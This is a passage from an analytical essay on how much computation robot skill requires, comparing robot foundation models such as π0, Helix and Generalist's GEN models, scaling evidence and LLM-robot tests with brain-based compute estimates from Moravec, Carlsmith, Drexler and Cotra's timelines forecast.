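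On each call, π0 receives pictures from two or three cameras, an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and the robot's current joint angles. A vision encoder turns each picture into 256 tokens, which a language model processes together with the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the language model's internal results to refine random numbers into a sequence of 50 movement commands. It does this in ten passes, using a method called flow matching. The resulting movements are smooth and continuous, unlike those produced by choosing from a fixed set of tokens, as language models usually do.

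At 50 commands a second, the sequence covers one second of movement. The robot carries out the first half and then calls the model again, so the model receives a new observation only about twice a second.

The next table gives the estimated computation for one call with three cameras, using two FLOP per parameter per token. Physical Intelligence measured the times on a consumer graphics card.

| Part of π0 | Parameters | FLOP per call | Share of FLOP | Time |
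|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 0.4 billion | 6 × 10^11 | 15% | 14 ms |
| Language model, without its word table | 2 billion | 3.2 × 10^12 | 78% | 32 ms |
| Action expert, ten passes | 0.3 billion | 3 × 10^11 | 7% | 27 ms |

The action expert does 7% of the arithmetic but takes 37% of the time, because its ten passes have to run one after another. This delay can matter more for a robot than the amount of arithmetic.

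Helix, a model for humanoid robots from the company Figure, and GR00T N1, from the chip maker NVIDIA, divide the work more sharply between a slow part that interprets the scene and the instruction and a fast part that produces the movements. The developers give the following sizes and rates.

| Model | Vision-language part | Its runs per second | Action part | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
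| π0 | 3 billion | about 2 | 300 million | up to 50 |
| Helix | 7 billion | 7 to 9 | 80 million | 200 |
| GR00T N1 | 1.3 billion | 10 | 0.9 billion | 120 |

### The small size of the action parts

Helix's action part has about 1% of the parameters, but it runs more often than the part that interprets the scene, so it would do about 22% of the arithmetic if both parts processed the same number of tokens on each run. Still, in π0 and Helix the network that produces the movements is much smaller than the one that interprets the scene, as it was in the tiny policies that played Atari games. Once a good representation exists, producing the next command seems to require little computation.

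That doesn't show how much computation motor control takes as a whole. Training π0 and Helix on robot data also adjusts the vision-language part, which can then learn things that matter only for movement, such as where to grip a mug. Some of what looks like perception in the table may therefore be control. The action part also has to run fast, which gives designers a reason to keep it small whatever the task needs.

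The action parts have also grown. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7, from April 2026, combines a language model of 4 billion parameters with an action expert of 860 million. The action expert is nearly three times the size of π0's, while the vision-language part is only about a third larger.

Physical Intelligence also compared π0 with a 470-million-parameter version that had no vision-language pretraining. Averaged over five tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work, the full model scored 0.88 and the small one 0.31. Their scores for taking toast out of a toaster were 0.75 and 0. The small model lacked both the size and the pretraining, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two accounts for its lower scores, or whether it failed at seeing or at moving.

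### GEN-0 and the case for large models

The main evidence that physical skill needs large models comes from *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which the robotics company Generalist published in November 2025. Generalist trained models of different sizes on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. It then measured how well each model predicted the next action in a long task excluded from the training data.

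The robotics company Generalist found that its models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, however much more data they were trained on, while those with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve. It calls this plateau ossification, a term from research on language models, where the plateau had appeared in models of around 10 million parameters. Because the threshold was so much higher in robotics, the company concluded that its result echoes Moravec's paradox, and that perception and dexterity demand "far more computational complexity than abstract reasoning".

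The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the two thresholds can't be compared directly. The models with 10 million and 1 billion parameters reached their limits on different data and different measures of error. A language model with 10 million parameters also does no meaningful abstract reasoning. Language models that reason well have far more than 7 billion parameters, so GEN-0 is small by comparison.

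The result also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from perception and how much from control. A larger model might predict the next action better because it recognises more kinds of object, represents movement more finely, or retains more of the activities in the recordings. To find out, Generalist would have to enlarge the encoder and the rest of the network separately, as researchers have done with game-playing agents.

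Next-action error is an imperfect measure of skill. If a person could reach around an obstacle on the left or the right, a model that predicts the average of the two has a moderate error but hits the obstacle. Generalist used a second measure that penalises such averages. When it compared eight sets of training data on tasks modelled on real workplaces, the set with the worst next-action error did best on the second measure, though the differences were only a few per cent.

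Generalist tested GEN-0 on real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were judging. The tests varied the amount of pretraining data but not the size of the model. More pretraining data raised the success rate, and the best versions were also trained on all 550 hours of recordings available for the particular tasks. The evidence that larger models do better therefore comes from their prediction error rather than from robots completing tasks. All of this evidence comes from Generalist, which sells the models.

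### Scaling laws for robots

Generalist found that the error after training on a particular set of tasks followed a power law in the amount of pretraining data:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the number of recorded movements, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the task. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth. The company uses the formula to predict how well a model for handling clothes would perform after a billion recorded movements.

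This law has no term for error that scaling cannot remove, unlike the one Henighan and colleagues fitted to images and text, so it implies that enough data would bring the error to zero. But people do the same job in slightly different ways, so some of the error must be unpredictable, and the curve should eventually flatten.

Academic work supports the same conclusion as Generalist's data. Sebastian Sartor and Neil Thompson's *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, a survey of 327 papers, found that robot performance improves as a power law with data, model size and compute, and improves faster than performance on language tasks. This is evidence against the idea that robots benefit unusually little from more resources. But the papers used different robots, tasks and definitions of success, and robotics has few shared tests, so the survey is better evidence that scaling helps than of how much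 it helps.

### From GEN-0 to GEN-1

In April 2026 Generalist introduced GEN-1, which it had trained on more than half a million hours of recordings. The table compares its success rates on three tasks with those of GEN-0 and of the same kind of network without pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
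| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task. It folded a box in 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 each took about 34. Generalist says that GEN-1 does not reach 99% reliability on some of the tasks tried, and that some jobs would need even higher reliability.

The pretraining recordings came from people wearing sensors and contained no robot data, so GEN-1 got its first data from its robot's body during that hour. Learning to operate a particular set of motors apparently takes little data once a model has learned how hands and objects behave. GEN-1 learned general knowledge from the half million hours of recordings, including what objects look like and how they move when someone handles them.

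GEN-1 doesn't strengthen the argument about model size. It had more data and compute than GEN-0, but also better algorithms, reinforcement learning and new software around the model, and Generalist did not report how much each contributed. In a separate post, the company wrote that about 99% of GEN-1's parameters were trained from scratch rather than taken from a vision-language model, and called vision-language training a "crutch" for developers who lack robot data. In the same post, it treats the old choice between working on perception and working on control as a mistake, which fits poorly with its earlier reading of Moravec.

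### Compute, data and hardware

In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models for handling objects were trained with about 1% of the compute used for the largest AI models in other fields. We might expect the opposite if physical skill needed more compute than reasoning.

| Model | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|
| π0 | 6.1 × 10^22 |
| Helix | 8.8 × 10^22 |
| GR00T N1 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
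| GR00T N1.5 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Grok 4, a language model | 5.0 × 10^26 |

Even these totals overstate the compute for learning to move, because they include the training of the vision-language model that each robot model started from. For training on robot tasks alone, the largest figure Epoch AI found was about 10^23 FLOP, or 0.02% of Grok 4's total. The estimates leave out the compute for generating artificial training data, which can be larger. One of the NVIDIA models that supplied data for GR00T N1 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimates also leave out several important robot models whose compute Epoch AI couldn't estimate, including Google's Gemini Robotics.

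Many of the robot models come from companies that also train far larger language models, so the developers could have used more compute if they had thought it would help. Epoch AI concludes that something other than compute is holding robots back, probably a shortage of data. Its conclusion is based on the views of robotics experts, not an experiment, but the developers' choices are good evidence for it.

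Generalist's result is compatible with data having been the bottleneck. A larger model helps only if there is enough data to train it, and until recently there wasn't. Assuming that one second of recording makes 1,000 tokens, training a model with 7 billion parameters once on GEN-0's 270,000 hours would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. π0 took at least as much, including its vision-language training. As data accumulate, compute could become the bottleneck. Epoch AI expects that robots might then improve quickly, because developers have so much compute in reserve.

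Robot data are scarce because people have to record them deliberately, usually by steering a robot by remote control or wearing recording equipment, whereas they produce text in the course of other activities. Videos of people at work are plentiful, but they don't record forces or joint movements. Simulators can generate as much data as needed, but they still model friction too poorly to replace real data for delicate handling.

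The quantity of data can't be the whole explanation either. GEN-0's recordings last 17 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet a four-year-old can handle a much wider range of objects in unfamiliar places. Generalist found that the quality and diversity of recordings mattered more than their volume. Better learning methods might also allow robots to learn more from the same recordings.

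Lacking a sense of touch may also hold robots back. People feel a key slip or a jar lid give, while many robots have only cameras and joint sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult household challenges says he expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence did both with vision alone, by training on more demonstrations, so touch is less necessary than he had thought. It may still be useful, since Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence succeeded in only about 52% of attempts across the challenges. Its robot also took about five times as long as a person to use a key.

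Some limits are mechanical. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, and one of Amazon's most capable warehouse arms can barely move from its place. A robot also has to carry its own chip or tolerate network delay. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers run its models in the cloud, which gives a robot access to larger chips but adds that delay.

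### Whether the vision-language part is the limit

*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026; also published on Substack by ameliakmichael) argues that the vision-language part of a robot model is usually not the bottleneck. Once it can identify the objects on a table and understand the instruction, improving that part further doesn't help it plan better movements. As evidence, the essay notes that robot developers use small open models and that the release of a new leading language model hardly affects robotics.

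Both observations have another possible explanation. Developers may choose small models because large ones are too slow, and a new leading model can't improve robots that don't use it. Berman and colleagues ran a better test by connecting leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google directly to robots.

In one set of tests, language models moved a simulated arm in a kitchen by giving seven numbers at a time. After each movement, the model received new pictures and readings from force sensors in the gripper. The simulator waited for every answer, so the time a model took to respond did not affect the results. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none. More reasoning made little difference to most models, so neither slow responses nor too little reasoning can explain most of the failures.

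Berman and colleagues then varied the sensory information they gave the models. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made almost no difference. Every model improved a great deal when it could move a cursor over the gripper camera's picture and read off what was there and how far away it was. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks. With a walking robot, a compass reading helped every model, while most extra camera views did not.

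The essay is right about naming objects, but probably wrong if "vision-language part" includes judging where things are. The models could identify a plate but often misjudged its position relative to the gripper, though newer models judged position better. When the researchers replaced the pictures with detailed written descriptions, older Claude models did better, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, presumably because they could get more from the pictures than the descriptions conveyed.

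Adding a specialised policy makes up much of the remaining shortfall. Berman and colleagues paired the language models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace. The pairs succeeded far more often than the language models alone. On familiar tasks, though, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models overrode good proposals. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete, the strongest language models improved on its results, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share.

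These tests date from July 2026 and do not include the latest models. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) argues that models such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra are beginning to overcome older models' weaknesses in spatial and physical understanding, but that they are still slow between commands and perform far worse than dedicated robot systems.

### What robots can do reliably in 2026

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence for robots that act without a script or a human operator. These are some of the tasks they assessed.

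| Task | Best results | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed items in a warehouse | Over 99% reliable, near human speed | Commercial use |
| Surveying the seabed and pipelines | Several years of paid work | Commercial use |
| Delivering food | Paying customers, in small zones | Pilot |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | About 95% over one hour, four times slower than a person | Laboratory |
| Folding basic laundry | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Laboratory |
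| Cleaning a kitchen | Separate parts of the job | Laboratory, with severe limits |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Positions planks while a person drives the screws | Early research |

Robots move around more reliably than they handle objects, mainly because small position errors rarely matter when a robot is travelling. Handling works commercially where a company can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot and the items vary little. One company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection. Robots usually work three to ten times more slowly than people, but Rivière and Denain think this slowness matters less than it seems, since a robot can work for 20 hours a day or while its owner is out.

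Homes are much harder for robots to work in. Robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). GEN-1's 99% is consistent with this because it applies to a few tasks that Generalist chose and collected data for.

Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Poor transfer could come from perception or from behaviour. A robot may fail to recognise the handle of an unfamiliar dishwasher, or it may recognise the handle but not have learned how to pull it.

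Several models have since made progress on transfer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that operated kitchen appliances it had not trained on and folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry data. In March, the company had added short- and long-term memory to its models for tasks longer than ten minutes.

In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported a robot that could copy a new task from one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to its weights. It succeeded in 59% of attempts across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data raised this to 83% while changing the weights by less than 0.15%. Such a small change suggests that pretraining had already supplied most of both the perception and the movement skills.

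Robots are still unreliable at long jobs in new settings. According to NVIDIA, whose technology Skild AI uses, Skild's S1 model succeeded at about 66% of the steps in new tasks, compared with 9% for a similar system. At 66% per step and without retries, a robot would finish a ten-step job less than 2% of the time. S1 can recover from some errors, but potting a plant or brewing coffee can take dozens of steps.

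## What brains suggest about the compute required

Animals easily do most of what robots still do unreliably, and anatomists have measured animal brains. Estimating how much computation a given amount of brain tissue performs would therefore show how much is enough to see, move and think. It might also show how evolution divided that computation between perception and behaviour.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

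Moravec started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers knew roughly what it does and had written programs that do something similar. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals differences in brightness, over space or over time, in its own patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckoned that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, which gives

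10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

He then scaled up by volume. By his figures, the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, and a good gaming graphics card now does.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and later chess programs needed far less computation. In 2009 a phone program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a strong tournament while examining fewer than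 20,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue.

The estimate assumes that every cubic centimetre of brain computes as much as a cubic centimetre of retina, but there is little reason to expect that. The retina is unusually thin and compact, and its cells have fewer connections than cells in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain.

The ratio of 100,000 is also doubtful. Moravec took the retina to be less than a centimetre square. The inside of an eyeball is about 22 millimetres across, and the retina lines roughly 70% of it, an area of about 11 square centimetres. If the retina is a quarter of a millimetre thick, which is typical, the brain has only about 5,000 times its volume, and the estimate falls to 5 × 10^12. Scaling by neuron count instead of volume would lower the estimate to 10^12, since the 1998 article gives the retina 100 million neurons and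 the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled that an earlier calculation of his, also based on neuron count, had come to 10^13.

This method assigns the same rate of computation to all tissue, so each region's estimated share of the computation is its share of the volume or of the neurons. It therefore can't show whether perception takes more computation than behaviour, whichever ratio we choose.

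Moravec had a separate reason for thinking that perception needs so much computation. In *ripples and puddles*, he granted that existing computers might seem fast enough for reasoning but called the same idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second and a program has to test thousands or millions of hypotheses against that data. But he expected human-level thought to need a lot of computation too, arguing in a published exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998), that most of our intelligence is unconscious and also requires trillions of operations a second.

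### Carlsmith's and Drexler's estimates

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods. He gives most weight to one that counts the signals arriving at synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If each signal requires 1 to 100 FLOP, to cover its effect on the receiving neuron and some learning, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21.

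Carlsmith treats the retina as weaker evidence. Moravec's estimate covers the detection of edges and movement, but neuroscientists have since found that the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Two neural networks that predict the signals of real retinal cells suggest how much Moravec may have left out. Carlsmith estimates that the first needs about 10^7 FLOP per second for each cell that sends a fibre to the brain. The second needs about 10^5 FLOP per cell every 0.83 milliseconds, or 1.2 × 10^8 per second. With a million such cells, the retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Multiplying by Moravec's brain-to-retina ratio of 100,000 gives 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per second for the whole brain.

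That probably overstates the requirement, because a network that imitates a cell's exact signals may do far more arithmetic than the cell's job needs. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a V100, an older AI chip. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, which is 200,000 times its real capacity of about 10^14. Counting the parts of a neuron could also overestimate its useful computation.

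Another method compares the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, with programs that do a similar task. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* notes that programs now recognise images about as well as people do, equates their compute with the visual cortex's, and scales up to the whole brain. As an illustration, ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, uses about 10^10 FLOP per image, or 10^11 per second at ten images a second. If the visual cortex did only this and made up a fifth of the brain, the brain would need 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. If naming objects were only 1% of the visual cortex's work, the brain would need 5 × 10^13. Nobody knows the right percentage, which is one reason Carlsmith treats such estimates as only weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

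In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler compared brains with machines on individual tasks that machines already did about as well as people, such as recognising images and transcribing speech. For each task, he estimated the fraction of the brain that does it and the fraction of a 10^15 FLOP per second machine needed to do it at human speed. If a task uses 1% of the brain and 0.1% of the machine, the machine has the capacity of ten brains. He estimated a ratio of about ten or more across the different tasks, which would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP per second or less.

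| Estimate for the whole brain | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998, by volume | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, from synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 |
| Networks that imitate retinal cells, at Moravec's ratio | 10^18 to 10^19 |
| Erdil, from synapses | 10^14 to 10^16 |
| Drexler, from working systems | 10^14 or less |

Drexler's method has the advantage of measuring how much compute a task needs rather than what neurons do. But his tasks were mostly perception and language, because machines could do those. In 2019 no machine could plan a person's week or run a laboratory, so he had no system to compare with the brain areas used for such tasks. His figure for the whole brain assumes that matching those areas takes as little compute as matching the areas used for sight and hearing.

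### How the brain divides its neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples. They found about 86 billion neurons in a human brain. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, has 69 billion of them. The cerebral cortex has 16 billion, and the rest of the brain has fewer than one billion.

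Neuron counts probably overstate how much of the brain's computation goes into motor control. By that measure the share is four fifths, much as Moravec would have expected, but about 50 billion of the cerebellum's neurons are tiny granule cells with around four inputs each, while a typical neuron in the cortex has thousands. The granule cells therefore receive about 2 × 10^11 of the brain's 10^14 or more connections. The cerebellum makes up about 10% of the brain's mass, and Carlsmith estimates that it uses less than 10% of the energy. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected, though others have severe problems. African elephants have three times as many neurons as people do, and nearly all of them are in the cerebellum.

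Within the cortex, vision takes up much more space than any other sense. The neuroscientist David Van Essen found that visual areas cover about half of the cortex in macaque monkeys and about a quarter in humans. The prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning and in holding goals in mind, is smaller. Herculano-Houzel's group found that it contains about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates. Teams that draw its borders differently find a larger share in humans than in monkeys.

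Comparing the two species suggests that sophisticated behaviour takes more compute than perception, although these shares seem to suggest the opposite. A macaque has about 1.7 billion neurons in its cortex. If neurons were spread evenly across the cortex, visual areas would contain about 0.9 billion in a macaque and 4 billion in a human, and the rest of the cortex would contain 0.9 billion and 12 billion. Macaques see about as well as people do. Most of the additional neurons in humans are outside the visual areas, and presumably some of them account for what people can do and macaques can't.

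Even an exact neuron count would be weak evidence of how much computation a function requires, because neurons differ in how many connections they have, as the granule cells show, and in how often they fire. Labels such as "visual" also oversimplify what an area does. In people blind from an early age, "visual" cortex responds to Braille and speech, so the size of the visual areas partly reflects how much visual input arrives, not only how much tissue vision needs.

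The size of a brain area also does not indicate how long it works on a problem. The visual system recognises a face in a fraction of a second, while deciding whether to change jobs can take someone weeks. If a prefrontal area a third the size of the visual cortex spends a million times as long on its problem, the decision takes far more computation than the recognition. The same two functions can therefore rank in opposite orders by FLOP per second and by total FLOP, as they can in a machine.

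### A billion bits in and ten bits out

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), compared how much information enters the nervous system with how much comes out as behaviour. An eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that detect colour in daylight. Each can transmit about 270 bits per second, which makes 1.6 billion bits per second for the eye. (The optic nerve carries far less, which is why LeCun's estimate of a child's visual data is so much lower.)

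The brain's output is tiny by comparison. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for many other activities, including speaking, playing video games and memorising digits in competitions. Meister had earlier suggested to Carlsmith that various kinds of movement produce 10 to 40 bits per second.

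The number of bits that enter and leave a process doesn't determine how much computation happens in between. The need to reduce a billion bits to ten therefore doesn't show that perception accounts for nearly all of the computation. Carlsmith gives the example of factoring RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits. The factors take no more bits to write than the number itself, yet finding them took the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core. Choosing the next move in a game of Go yields fewer than nine bits, but a program may examine thousands of positions to choose that move. The low rate of output shows that people act on few choices per second, but those choices may still be hard to make.

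Zheng and Meister find the low rate puzzling, because a single neuron can transmit about as many bits per second as the whole person. They suggest that the brain has an outer part that handles fast sensory and motor signals in parallel, and an inner part that handles one thing at a time.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the brain works at more than ten bits per second. They argue that this figure counts deliberate choices, such as which key to press, but leaves out the continuous control of posture, grip and balance that makes those choices possible. A typist's fingers constantly correct for small errors, and none of those corrections appears in the text. The rates for the eye and for behaviour also measure different things, since the first is the maximum the cones could transmit, most of it redundant, and the second is what remains after removing everything predictable.

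The objection is sound, but even if continuous control multiplied the output by 1,000, the eye's input would still be about 160,000 times greater. If most of the brain's output is motor correction, then deliberate behaviour is a small part of that output, layered on top of a fast control system. This is close to how designers have built recent robots.

### Insect brains

Insects show how little computation some kinds of behaviour need. A fruit fly finds food, courts mates and lands on ceilings with a brain of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which a collaboration called FlyWire mapped in full in 2024. At Erdil's rate of 1 to 100 signals per synapse per second, that brain does the equivalent of 5 × 10^7 to 5 × 10^9 FLOP per second. The standard Atari network falls within this range, using about 3 × 10^8 FLOP per second when it chooses 15 actions a second.

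Desert ants navigate with fewer than a million neurons. An ant can wander hundreds of metres in search of food and then walk straight home across bare ground. It keeps a running total of the distance and direction it has travelled, measuring direction partly from polarised light in the sky. This integrates perception with memory and a goal. In 2017 Thomas Stone and colleagues traced the circuit that probably does this in bees, and a model built from it guided a simulated bee home.

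More than half of a fly's neurons are in the optic lobes, which process vision. As in the small game-playing agents, most of the network is used for perception and little for choosing actions. However, flies and ants have a limited set of behaviours and hardly have to learn them. Moravec noted that an insect's genome, at a few hundred million bits, is large enough to specify the connections of each of its hundred thousand or so neurons. The behaviour evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and each insect inherits it. Insects are therefore good evidence that some useful behaviour takes little computation to run, but not that it takes little to learn.

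### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec explained his paradox by evolution. In the 1988 passage that *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* reprints, he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience" of the world, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, people think abstract thought is difficult because they are bad at it, but it should be relatively easy for a machine.

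Erdil thinks that a skill's age alone can't be the explanation, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil proposes that evolution produces an excellent design for a skill only if the skill is old and doing it better strongly improved an animal's chances of leaving offspring. Sight and movement meet both conditions, but until recently communication met only the first, because an animal gains little from signalling well to others that can't understand it.

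He also argues that the human genome is too small to contain the brain's connection strengths. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. The genome can specify the brain's general layout, the rules for learning and some basic instincts, but each person has to learn the rest. On this view, evolution corresponds to researchers' search for a good network and a good way to train it, rather than to the training itself.

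A foal walks within hours of birth, so some motor skills don't need to be learned. The human genome's 750 megabytes leave plenty of room for a compact controller, such as the 867-parameter one that drove Ha and Schmidhuber's racing car.

Erdil argues that people can only be ahead on a task because their brains have better algorithms for it, since current AI systems already use more compute and far more data than a person. Machines could then need extra compute to make up for worse algorithms, and they should need it most for the oldest skills. Vision doesn't obviously fit this pattern. The Large vision transformer uses about 4 × 10^12 FLOP per second to encode ten 336 by 336 pixel images each second. If a brain computes at 10^15 FLOP per second, a fifth of it would use 2 × 10^14, about 50 times as much. The visual cortex does more than an encoder, but the comparison doesn't suggest that machines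 need an unusually large amount of compute to see.

### Narayanan's objection and the order of events

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects both versions. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he says that testing the paradox would mean plotting how hard a sample of tasks is for people against how hard it is for AI, and seeing whether the points slope downwards. Nobody has done this, and he thinks the apparent slope comes from the choice of tasks. Measuring the brightness of a picture is easy for both people and machines, so nobody writes papers about it. Predicting stock prices or deciphering a lost script is hard for both, so few serious researchers try. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and any list of those will show the paradox.

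He also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. It may need the older abilities to work, not merely rest on top of them as Moravec thought, in which case no one could build reasoning before them. He suggests that machine reasoning advances in fields with quick, accurate feedback, such as chess, and stalls in fields without it, such as law.

As of December 2026, robots still can't reliably clean an unfamiliar kitchen, though computers have succeeded at many other tasks. Computers did arithmetic in the 1950s, beat the chess champion in 1997, matched people at labelling photographs in the 2010s and wrote fluent text in the early 2020s. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing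 problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions, as Terence Tao describes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

The two ends of that list fit the evolutionary explanation. In December 2024 Erdil ranked mathematics and programming ahead of plumbing and surgery. He proposed that the further the best people are ahead of the average person with the same training, the less evolution has optimised the skill, and the sooner machines should master it. Mathematics fits this pattern well. These results also count against the claims in Narayanan's essay that AI reasoning able to replace human experts in science is "still very much unsolved" and that superhuman reasoning is a myth.

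The middle of the list fits less well. Object recognition is hundreds of millions of years older than language, yet machines learned it first. Robots walk better than they handle objects, though both abilities are old.

Narayanan's point about feedback explains more of the list. Programs can check a proof, a chess move or a piece of code, and by 2012 researchers had a million correctly labelled photographs. A simulator can detect at once whether a walking robot has fallen, but simulators still model the friction between fingers and cloth poorly. Feedback also explains why METR's agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than under automatic tests.

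The two explanations give different predictions for skills that are new in evolution and hard to check, such as managing a company. Erdil expected AI to take over substantial parts of senior management fairly early, although he thought a lack of data would slow it down. If feedback is what matters, AI should take over management late. So far AI has advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than in work like management, which favours the feedback explanation. But this comparison isn't a proper test either, because researchers and journalists chose these milestones rather than sampling at random from the tasks people do.

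### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines used the brain to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from Carlsmith's work. Her central assumption was that such a model would use about 10^16 FLOP per second to run, ten times his best guess for the brain, to allow for designs less efficient than evolution's. To get from there to the cost of training, she multiplied three quantities:

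training FLOP = F × H × D

Here F is the compute needed to run the model for one second, H is the horizon length in seconds, and D is the number of samples the model learns from. In her report, horizon length means how much experience it takes, on average, to determine whether a change in the model's behaviour was an improvement. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take months for one that learns to run a company from the company's profits.

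Suppose F is 10^16 and D is 3 × 10^14, both close to her central assumptions. The table shows the result for the four horizons that mark the limits of her "short", "medium" and "long" ranges.

| Horizon length | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 × 10^30 |
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 3 × 10^33 |
| 1 million seconds (12 days) | 3 × 10^36 |
| 1 billion seconds (32 years) | 3 × 10^39 |

The estimate of the compute needed to run a brain covers seeing, moving and planning together. The forecast distinguishes them when it estimates training compute, because perception gives quick feedback and strategy gives slow feedback. The possible horizons, which reflect how long feedback takes, span nine orders of magnitude, compared with four for Carlsmith's main range for brain compute. The forecast therefore depended more on how people learn to act than on how much the brain computes. Cotra gave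 medium horizons the most weight. Hilton and colleagues' experiments with artificially delayed rewards support multiplying by the horizon only when it is long.

She also included two estimates that don't use horizon length. One counts the computation a person's brain does from birth to about age 30, which is a billion seconds at 10^15 FLOP per second, or 10^24 FLOP. She raised that to about 10^27 FLOP because machines learn less efficiently than people. The other counts the computation done by every nervous system that has ever evolved, about 10^41 FLOP. Weighing everything, she put the median date for affordable transformative AI at about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

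Language models have since learned fairly long tasks with far less compute than this formula implies. Agents now complete software tasks that take a person about a working week, or 144,000 seconds. With the same F and D, that horizon implies 4 × 10^35 FLOP, about a billion times the most compute anyone has used to train a model. The models needed far less because they learned first from text, which gives feedback on every token, and only then from rewards. Cotra had allowed for something like this by giving 20% of the weight to short horizons. Current models also can't yet do everything that her definition requires, so they show only that one kind of week-long work took less compute to learn than the formula implies.

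### Byrnes's case for less compute

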